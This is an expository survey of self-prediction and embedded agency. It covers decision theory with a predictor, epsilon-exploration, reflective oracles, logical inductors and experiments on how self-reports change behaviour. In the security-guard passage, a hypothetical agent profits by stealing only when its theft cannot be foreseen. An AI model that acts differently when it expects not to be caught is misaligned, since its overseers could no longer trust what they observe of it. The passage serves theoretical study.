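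Liu and Price allow that the man might carry a phone that predicts his breakfast while he deliberates. They don't count the phone as part of him, because it takes no responsibility for the decision. If we counted the man and his phone as one agent, that agent could predict its choice while deliberating. So their limit is one of principle only if we define the agent in a way that excludes the phone.

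They also think much of the dispute is about words, because Joyce calls a growing intention a belief and his opponents don't. In later work, Joyce argued that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* similarly describes the thesis Joyce rejects as the claim that it is irrational to take such evidence into account.

### Judging an act one is certain not to do

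The debate matters for formal agents because many of them judge an act A by P(B|A), the probability of a consequence B given A. As with the ten-dollar bill, the usual formula, P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't do A. The strong thesis doesn't help, because the formula also gives no answer without a value for P(A).

Ramsey thought that a person could have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. Rabinowicz suggests that decision theory could likewise take conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. An agent could then have probabilities conditional on an option it is certain not to take, but they may not be sensible. When P(A) is 0, the rule P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A) becomes 0 = P(B|A) × 0, which is true whatever P(B|A) is. An agent that is certain it will take the five dollars could therefore consistently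 believe that taking the ten would get it nothing, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem can prove.

It is also hard to keep a probability for the act out of the agent's beliefs when it faces a good predictor. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is 90% likely to be right given either forecast, and also 90% likely to be right given either act. Let a be the probability of the act and b the probability that the predictor forecasts it. Then

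a = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) and b = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a),

and the only solution is a = b = 1/2. The agent has assigned its act a probability without meaning to.

Levi uses this kind of calculation against Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor fills two boxes according to whether it expects the agent to take one or both. He concludes that it isn't a proper decision problem. That conclusion is hard for an embedded agent to accept, because others in its world may be able to predict it. Demski and Garrabrant add that standard Bayesian theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If an agent's program determines its act and the agent knows the program, the theory requires it to be certain what it will do, so it can't follow Levi's advice without giving up part of that theory.

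### Exploration the agent cannot foresee

Another approach is to keep the agent from ever being certain which action it will take. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each available action with at least some small probability, even if it thinks another is better. P(A) is then never 0, and the agent can learn from experience what A leads to.

This can correct the mistake of the agent that always takes the left path, worth 5, because only cosmic-ray damage would send it right, where a healthy agent gets 10 and a damaged one −100. Suppose damage sends it right on one trip in a million, and exploration sends it right on one trip in a hundred. Almost all its trips to the right are now healthy ones. Its expected value given that it goes right is

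(0.01 × 10 − 0.000001 × 100)/(0.01 + 0.000001),

or about 9.99, so it learns that going right is better.

However, this works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Suppose it explores on every hundredth trip and knows the schedule. On the other 99 trips it knows it won't explore, so only damage could send it right, and its estimate for those trips is still −100. It can treat every hundredth trip as a special case and not apply what it learns there to the others. If it can also rule out damage, the 0/0 problem returns on those 99 trips.

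Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that prevents this. If the agent is too sure that it will take an action, it takes a different one. For example, if it is more than 99% sure that it will go left, it goes right. The rule works like the contrary program, except that the designers include it on purpose. The agent is therefore always wrong when it is more than 99% sure. A forecast of exactly 99% isn't quite accurate either, because an agent that prefers the left path then goes left every time. The threshold causes the same difficulty as the sentence "You assign probability less than 0.9 to this sentence".

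The rule requires the agent to have a probability for its own act, which the strong thesis excludes. It also gives that probability a use, contrary to Spohn's argument. But it supports the weak thesis, since the agent should never be completely certain which option it will take.

### The security guard

Exploration shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's program.

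Suppose the job is worth 1,000 to the agent and the object it would guard is worth 50. If the agent steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may not be able to foresee the theft, or may not think a single theft is worth punishing. The agent keeps the job and gains 50, so its experience suggests that stealing is worthwhile. If it then makes stealing its normal policy, the interviewer can foresee this and won't hire it, so the agent loses 1,000 by trying to gain 50.

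The agent's estimate was accurate for thefts that nobody could foresee. It failed because anyone who can predict the agent can foresee its normal policy but not its experiments. More experiments of the same kind would not correct the error and would only make the agent more confident that stealing is worthwhile.

### When a predictor announces its forecast

A predictor can also affect an agent by telling it the forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses Bob, who sees a machine's prediction of what he will do and wants to rebel against it. The machine can't always be right if Bob can always rebel. The contrary program does rebel successfully, but a person might find that he can't, however much he wants to.

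If an agent always does the opposite of the forecast it hears, no announced forecast can be accurate, and the predictor can be right only by keeping its forecast secret. An agent that sometimes does what it hears forecast raises a different problem. Suppose a woman can spend Sunday at the beach, at a museum or at home, and responds to forecasts as follows.

| Forecast she hears | What she does | Is the forecast correct? |
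|---|---|---|
| Beach | Goes to the beach | Yes |
| Museum | Goes to the museum | Yes |
| Home | Goes to the beach | No |

The predictor will be right whether it announces "beach" or "museum," so if it wants her at the museum, it can send her there by predicting that she will go. She may prefer the beach, but she can't complain that the forecast was wrong.

With three options, she has 27 possible patterns of response. In eight of them, she never does what the predictor announces, so no announcement is correct. In twelve, exactly one announcement is correct, and in the remaining seven at least two are, so the predictor can choose among them. But her pattern of response determines which announcements are correct, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she can set up her responses to her own advantage. For example, if she goes to the beach whatever she hears, "beach" is the only correct announcement,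 and the predictor can't steer her.

To do this she has to decide how to respond before she hears the forecast, as in updateless decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A predictor could still steer her with an announcement she hadn't considered.

Bob can face the same difficulty without a machine if he predicts his own choice. If he wants to do the opposite of what he expects to do, he must either predict wrongly or act against his wishes. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* argues that it still doesn't seem fallacious for him to take his expectation into account. Joyce would leave that expectation out when calculating what each act is worth, which is reasonable for the woman choosing between walking and the bus. But Bob cares about defying the prediction, so he can't work out which act he prefers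 without knowing what he expects to do.

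## Self-models that remain consistent

Bob wants to defy his own predictions about whether he will go for a walk. If he can predict with a probability, and his urge to rebel changes gradually as that probability rises, then at least one probability he could state will match his actual chance of going.

### Why continuity helps

We can see why by plotting f in a square. The distance from the left edge is the probability p that Bob gives to going for a walk, and the height is his resulting chance of going, f(p). His probability is correct when the two are equal, which happens along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A curve with a break can jump across the diagonal without touching it.

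Suppose Bob is certain to go if p is 0.79 or less and certain to stay in if p is 0.81 or more. Between those values, his chance of going falls linearly, so f(p) = (0.81 − p)/0.02. Setting f(p) equal to p gives p = 0.81/1.02, or about 0.794. We can make his response sharper by narrowing this range.

| Range over which he wavers | Probability that matches his chance | His chance if he raises that probability by 0.001 |
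|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.745 |
| 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.794 | 0.744 |
| 0.799 to 0.801 | 0.7994 | 0.299 |
| None: he goes if p is below 0.8 and stays in otherwise | None | Not applicable |

As the range narrows, the matching probability approaches 0.8, but Bob must be increasingly precise to hit it. In the third row, an error of a thousandth changes his chance by half. This practical limit gets worse until the range disappears, when matching becomes impossible even in principle.

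The argument also works for many probabilities that affect one another. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function that turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list of the same length leaves at least one list unchanged.

We can repair the broken curve in the last row by joining its two pieces with a vertical line at 0.8, which crosses the diagonal at a height of 0.8. Then, when p is exactly 0.8, Bob tosses a weighted coin and goes out 80% of the time. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to such cases, where a single report can have a range of permitted outcomes.

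### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this repair to let programs query an oracle about themselves. In the theory of computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it couldn't compute by itself. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any ordinary program will finish. But it can't in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle, so it doesn't help two such programs predict each other.

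A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. The machines can also toss coins, so each has some chance of outputting 1 and otherwise outputs 0. Each question is whether a given machine M's chance of outputting 1 is greater than a given threshold p.

| M's chance of outputting 1 | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always 1, meaning yes |
| Below p | Always 0, meaning no |
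| Exactly p | Either answer, possibly at random |

Let M be a machine that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1. Then q would be 1 and M would never output 1, which is a contradiction.
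- If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0. Then q would be 0 and M would always output 1, which is also a contradiction.

So 1 − q is 1/2. The oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so M outputs 0 and 1 equally often. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must treat this machine the same way. If M used a threshold of 0.8, then by the same reasoning it would output 1 with probability 0.8, and the oracle would answer "yes" with probability 0.2.

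M therefore cannot make the oracle wrong by acting against its answer. The oracle gives an independent random answer each time, even when the question is repeated, so an onlooker who asks about M a moment later gets an answer that matches M's output only half the time. The oracle is right about the probabilities of M's outputs, but its answers give no information about what M will do on a particular run.

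A machine can still learn its own chances to any precision by varying the threshold. If its chance of outputting 1 is 0.3, the oracle answers "no" at 1/2, "yes" at 1/4 and "no" at 3/8, which places the chance between 0.25 and 0.375. If a threshold equals the chance, the answer may be random, but later answers will converge on the right number whichever answer was given.

A machine can ask a reflective oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle's answer then determines the behavior it predicts. The machine's probability of outputting 1 can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the oracle is correct in all three cases. There are therefore different reflective oracles, and they disagree about this machine.

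Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by applying a version of Kakutani's theorem to all machines and all questions together. Given any proposed set of probabilities for the oracle's answers and the machines' outputs, the rules permit certain new sets. At a threshold, they permit every probability from 0 to 1, which is the vertical line in Bob's square. The theorem shows that some set is among the new sets it leads to, and any such set gives a reflective oracle.

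### Agents that can consider agents like themselves

An agent can also use the oracle to make choices. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. In the construction by Fallenstein and colleagues, a machine outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, gets the answer 0, meaning no, and takes action 0. In general, the probability is above 1/2 exactly when the agent values action 1's outcome more.

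This agent avoids the five-and-ten problem, but only because its designers give it a program that calculates what would happen if the agent output 0 and if it output 1. The oracle doesn't help with the difficulty Demski and Garrabrant raised, which is how an agent could work this out from inside its world.

The method works even if the world contains other agents that use the oracle. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player in effect asks the oracle whether the second is more likely than not to play heads, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The second asks the same about the first, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If either player's chance of playing heads were not 1/2, the oracle's answers would be definite and lead to a contradiction, so each plays heads half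 the time.

This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. With one oracle, both go to the first café, and with another, both go to the second. The friends predict each other correctly because they share an oracle that already determines which café they choose. If each found a consistent set of predictions separately, they might go to different cafés.

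Reflective oracles also solve a problem about learning to predict others. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each starts with a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which of them the others are using.

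An agent that considers every strategy in a set normally needs to be more powerful than all of them, so it can't consider opponents like itself. Leike and colleagues give an example of a small set that avoids this problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to uncertainty about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

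AIXI can't appear in any environment it considers. Leike and colleagues avoid this limit with an agent that weighs every environment a machine with a reflective oracle can produce. The agent needs only the same oracle to calculate its predictions and choose its best action, so it can consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, acknowledge that it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. They supply the missing proof for players who know the rules of a repeated game and learn only about one another.

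When players don't know the rules, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players of matching pennies don't know what game they are in. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each starts out almost certain that if it departs from its routine, it will get nothing forever. Both therefore keep playing badly, even though each has a consistent model of a world that includes the other.

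The players avoid this if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The randomness makes them explore. Leike and colleagues show that the probability that each player is close to its best response then approaches 1. The players still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their predictions about actions they have stopped taking may be poor.

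Other recent work applies these tools to an agent's predictions of itself. In 2023, Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behavior after that. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct an agent of this kind whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves the corresponding problem for its embedded agents in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new variant called a reflective universal inductor.

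### What the oracle costs

No program can calculate the answers of a reflective oracle. Suppose one could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any question. Without consulting the oracle, a machine could run this program on the question of whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It could then output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since the machine tosses no coins, its probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0 or exactly 1, so the oracle must give a definite answer. An estimate within 1/3 of that answer falls on the same side of 1/2, so the machine outputs the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle would then be wrong about the machine, so no such program can exist.

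Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its estimate for each question so that it approaches the right value, but nobody can tell when the estimate is close.

Their program builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it proposes answers to the first k questions, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k. It then runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks whether the proposed answers break any rules. If they don't, it extends them to one more question at finer precision. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It goes back to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles.

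A reflective oracle is not a halting oracle, because its answers need not reveal whether a machine halts. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. When asked whether the probability of a 1 exceeds a threshold, the oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.3 and "no" for thresholds above 0.5, but either answer is allowed in between. Its answers can therefore be the same as those for a machine that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.4.

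*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency, mainly because it is limit-computable. But the paper considers the agent's need for unbounded computing power a serious limitation. Such an agent has no obvious use for faster hardware, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

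### Probability in place of truth

Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If such a language could, we could use quining to state the liar paradox in it.

Tarski's theorem can also prevent exact probabilities from being defined in arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir for assigning probabilities to sentences about whole numbers and observations. The framework fixes the meaning of arithmetic so that every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which the theorem rules out. Gaifman and Snir therefore ask only for a definition of the probabilities of basic observational sentences.

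Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a different approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They let a language describe the probabilities of its own sentences, but only to within a margin. Let P(φ) be the probability of a sentence φ. Their reflection principle is that if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. They prove, again with a version of Kakutani's theorem, that some assignment of probabilities satisfies both this principle and the ordinary rules of probability.

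A sentence G that is true if and only if P(G) is below 1/2 must have probability 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, the principle would give probability 1 to the claim "P(G) is below 1/2". That claim is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above 1/2, the principle would give probability 1 to the claim "P(G) is above 1/2". That claim implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, which is also a contradiction.

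An agent with these probabilities knows P(G) to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. It is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 1/2, but it gives a probability of 1/2 to the false claim that P(G) is below 1/2. The proof that such an assignment of probabilities exists doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

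### Beliefs as market prices

A logical inductor is less exact, but a program can compute it. *Logical Induction* defines it through an imaginary market, where each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The market prices every share each day, and we read the price as a probability, so 75 cents means 75%. A slow program also publishes more theorems every day.

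The traders in this market are also programs. Each day, a trader receives every price so far, including that day's, and calculates how many shares to buy or sell. An efficient trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where both are calculated under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can never lose more than $5. By day 100 it has gained $50, and its gains keep growing without limit.

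A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a theorem shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which one. If the trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, it pays $5 for shares that together must be worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Its prices must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient program could detect, because otherwise a trader could use the pattern to make money.

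To build such a market, we have to set prices that depend on trades, which themselves depend on the prices. We can do this if we require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. We then define a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot make a profit.

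For example, a trader might buy 10 × (0.8 − x) shares of a sentence at a price of x dollars. It buys one share at 70 cents, sells one at 90 cents and does nothing at 80 cents, so 80 cents is a stable price. A trader that buys one share at any price below 80 cents and sells one at 80 cents or more has no stable price.

The full construction gives every efficient trader a limited budget and combines them all into one large trader. It then tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. The large trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so this limit on its gain means that no efficient trader can.

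### How an inductor learns what it believes

Since a logical inductor is a program, a formal system that can describe programs can also describe the inductor's prices. The Introspection theorem covers sentences such as "On day n, the probability of φ is between 0.7 and 0.8". If the probability is 0.75, this sentence is true, and anyone can prove it later by running the inductor. A trader can use the price of φ to buy the sentence about that price whenever it sells for well below $1, so the price of such sentences must approach $1 on later days.

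The trader's orders must be continuous, so it can't switch suddenly from selling to buying as the price of φ crosses 0.7. It has to trade less and less as the price nears 0.7, which is why the theorem leaves out probabilities within a small margin of 0.7 or 0.8. As the margin shrinks, the interval can narrow too, so the inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities becomes increasingly precise.

A related theorem uses expected values instead of intervals. The inductor's expected value for its current probability of a sentence approaches that probability. In both theorems, the inductor learns a pattern across a sequence of sentences. Neither theorem guarantees that it will be right about a particular sentence on a given day, because it may not yet have learned how that sentence relates to its own prices.

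### A sentence about its own price

Anyone who wants to write a contrary sentence can use the inductor's program. For each day n, let χ_n be the sentence "The inductor gives this sentence a probability below p on day n". These are versions of the "less than 1/2" sentence, one for each day. By the Paradox Resistance theorem, the probability the inductor gives χ_n on day n approaches p as n grows.

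Let p be 0.8. If the price on day n is 70 cents, χ_n is true and each share will pay $1, so a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 85 cents, χ_n is false, so a seller gains 85 cents. If the price kept returning to either level, some trader could exploit the market by repeating the trade. The price must therefore converge to 80 cents.

When the price is very close to 80 cents, traders can no longer tell whether the sentence will be true. A price of 79.9999 cents makes it true and a price of 80 cents makes it false, but a trader's trades must vary continuously with the price, so the trader can't make opposite trades at two almost equal prices. If the sentences are true 80% of the time, a trader who buys every share at about 80 cents gains 20 cents on four days out of five and loses 80 cents on the fifth, and so breaks even.

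The sentences can't keep being true 90% of the time, because traders would then profit by buying every share. Nor can they keep being true 70% of the time, because traders would then profit by selling. *Logical Induction* shows that the running frequency of true sentences keeps returning as close to 80% as we like. This is weaker than showing that the frequency settles at 80%, since it might also keep moving away.

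*Logical Induction* uses the analogy of a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks what probability you give to this claim: "At exactly 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability for it should fall, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability should rise. As the hour approaches, your probability moves up and down within a smaller and smaller range around 80%, until you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below 80%.

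The friend can read off the answer, and afterwards so can you. The same is true of the inductor. Once the slow program has output a proof of what the price on day n was, whether χ_n is true is an ordinary fact about the past, and the inductor's later probabilities for it go to 0 or 1. The uncertainty lasts only while the inductor's answer can still change whether χ_n is true.

The market rewards the inductor for probabilities that match frequencies, even when a different probability would make its beliefs more accurate. If it always set the price at 79.9 cents, every χ_n would be true and its squared error would be about 0.04 a day. With a price near 80 cents and 80% of the sentences true, the average squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. But traders would exploit a market that stayed at 79.9 cents by repeatedly buying shares that always paid $1. An inductor therefore never accepts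 the kind of trade-off that Greaves called an epistemic bribe.

*Logical Induction* also describes how an inductor assesses a later day's paradoxical sentence with p = 0.5. If it assumes that the sentence's later probability will be exactly 0.5, it assigns the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence is then false. If it assumes that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5. The self-trust theorem needs its blurred threshold because an inductor shouldn't defer to its future self about a sentence that its future self is bound to get wrong.

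The heuristic estimators proposed in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* would need a similar device. Suppose an estimator must estimate a quantity that equals 1 if its estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Any estimate it gives will be wrong, so an estimator should not rely on its own later estimates without restriction. Continuity might help here too.

### What an inductor still doesn't know

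These theorems describe what happens in the long run, and *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its bounds on how long this takes are poor. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor, because a finite number of mistakes can't give a trader unlimited gains. Knowing that an agent is a logical inductor therefore doesn't tell us whether it is right about itself today. The algorithm also uses far too much computing time to be practical.

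At the threshold, the inductor's probability becomes more precise with more time, but the inductor never learns which side of the threshold the probability is on. If it could work this out efficiently, a trader could too, and the trader's orders would move the price. An observer with more computing power can calculate the answer.

The inductor's knowledge of its own formal system is limited in a similar way. Suppose it takes its theorems from Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent never approaches 1, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Unlike an agent limited to proof, the inductor can gain confidence in any stretch of reasoning it can specify in advance, even without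 a proof that the whole system is sound.

An agent could use an inductor to predict its own acts, although an inductor isn't a method for making decisions. If the agent follows a fixed rule that always sends it left, and the formal system can prove this for each day by working through the rule, the probability of going left approaches 1. Prediction is harder for the exploring agent whose designers make it go right whenever it is more than 99% sure of going left. "I will go left today" is then true exactly when the agent gives it a probability of at most 99%, so by the reasoning behind the Paradox Resistance theorem, that probability should approach 99%. If the agent goes left about 99% of the time as a result, it will go right on about one trip in a hundred without being able to tell beforehand which trip, and the designers will have the unpredictable exploration they wanted.

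## Experiments on self-observation in people and language models

Experiments can measure how much people and machines change when they report on themselves, and under which conditions. They can't confirm or refute the theorems about contrary programs and logical inductors, because a theorem is only a claim about what follows from its assumptions. For example, the predictor inside the contrary program fails even if a student correctly predicts her own exam score.

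To measure reactivity, researchers compare people who report on themselves during a task with people who do it without reporting. To measure accuracy, they compare a report with the fact it describes. Suppose one group of students predicts that it will remember 60% of a word list and then remembers 60%, while a group that makes no prediction remembers 50%. The first group's predictions are accurate, and making them raises its score by 10 percentage points.

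In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) warn that ratings of one's own thinking may never be truly accurate, because they influence the process they are meant to measure. This conflates whether a rating is accurate given its own influence with whether it shows what would have happened without it. The students who predicted 60% were right because their prediction was a fixed point, meaning that 60% was the score they would get after predicting it. They still don't know how well they would have done if nobody had asked, but that matters mostly to researchers studying ordinary memory.

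*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* uses the term "veridicality" for the accuracy of people's reports of their thoughts. A report can be inaccurate because it leaves out thoughts the person had or includes thoughts they never had. Someone could make both mistakes while doing the task exactly as well as she would have done in silence, so evidence that reporting doesn't affect performance is not evidence that the report is accurate.

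### Thinking aloud and explaining

In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that people can say their thoughts aloud during a task without changing how well they do it, because they are only putting into words what they are already attending to. If a researcher also asks them to explain their thoughts, they have to produce information they would not otherwise have needed, and this can change how they think.

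Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this proposal in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of speaking tended to make tasks take longer.

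Thinking aloud can change some people's performance even when its average effect is near zero. In one study that Double and Birney review, older adults who thought aloud while taking Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test based on visual patterns, gained an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this.

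Describing a face from memory can also make people remember it less well, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) argued that this doesn't count against his account, because people in these experiments must give a prescribed kind of description instead of voicing whatever thoughts they have.

Recent work mostly supports the distinction. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* (2025) found that thinking aloud affected neither future mathematics teachers' test results nor their assessments of themselves, but this evidence is fairly weak because it comes from comparing two separate studies. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports*, however, considers think-alouds likely to change how people read in a second language, because they must speak while they read.

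### Giving reasons for a preference

Asking people why they like something can change what they like. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked some of 49 students to analyze why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams. Those students agreed less with expert ratings than the others did. In a second study, with 243 students, those who analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking courses also chose courses that matched expert opinion less well.

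Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that disagreeing with an expert about jam doesn't prove that someone chose badly. They therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices later. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three showed humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans.

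The students then rated the posters, and each was unexpectedly allowed to take one home. The experimenter left the room while they chose, and the posters were rolled up so that she could not see which one each student had taken.

| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Monet (out of 9) | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Average rating of the balloon cartoon (out of 9) | 3.88 | 6.17 |
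| Chose a painting | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |

About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the students by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Those who had written reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people name the reasons that are easiest to put into words, even when these had little to do with their original reaction. A student may like a Monet poster without knowing why, notice that a haystack is a boring subject, conclude that she doesn't like the picture much, and choose a poster of a cat instead. Her original taste returns over the following weeks, so she ends up with the poster she likes less.

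When the students chose, those who had given reasons liked their posters as much as the others did. A student who said the cat was her favorite was therefore probably right about her taste at that moment, although giving reasons had changed it. Her report was a poor guide to how she would feel about the poster the following month.

The study is small and doesn't fully establish this explanation. If choosing the wrong kind of poster caused all the later regret, students who wrote reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as the rest. They were somewhat less satisfied, but the comparison isn't firm because the groups were small and depended partly on which posters the students chose. Analyzing reasons may also have less effect on people who know a subject well. In an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues describe, it changed the political attitudes of people who knew little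 about politics but not those of people who knew a lot.

### Predicting one's own memory

The largest body of evidence on reactivity concerns judgments of learning, in which people estimate how likely they are to remember something they have just studied. In a typical experiment, two groups study word pairs for the same length of time, and one group also makes a judgment about each pair within that time. Both groups then take a memory test.

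*Do Immediate Judgments of Learning Alter Memory Performance?* (Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf, 2025) pooled 175 experiments with 15,079 adults. It reports effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.22 means the average score rose by 0.22 of the typical spread between people. If scores are normally distributed, we can convert this into the share of the unasked group that an average member of the asked group would outscore.

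| Material | Effect of making judgments | Share of the unasked group that the average judge beats |
|---|---|---|
| All material | 0.22 | 59% |
| Related word pairs, such as "doctor–nurse" | 0.44 | 67% |
| Unrelated word pairs, such as "spoon–cloud" | −0.09 | 46% |

These effects are modest, and the true average may be smaller, because Ingendahl and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies in which judgments improve memory. An earlier paper, *A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning* (Double, Birney and Walker, 2018), also found a benefit for related pairs but no effect for unrelated ones.

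Undorf, Schäfer and Halamish (2024), in *Making Judgments of Learning Either Enhances or Impairs Memory*, disagree with both meta-analyses about unrelated pairs. Across their 17 experiments, making the judgments harmed memory for unrelated pairs about as much and as reliably as it helped memory for related ones. Experiments that showed one effect tended not to show the other.

One explanation for why predicting recall changes it has two parts. A learner judging whether she will remember a related pair such as "doctor–nurse" considers how the words are connected, which strengthens the connection in her memory, but judging any pair also takes time and attention away from studying. If the stronger connection improves recall by b and the lost study reduces it by c, recall changes by b − c for related pairs and by −c for unrelated pairs. For example, if b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the effects are 0.4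 and −0.1, so the experiment mainly shows a benefit. If a more demanding experiment raises c to 0.5, the effects become 0 and −0.5, and only the harm is visible.

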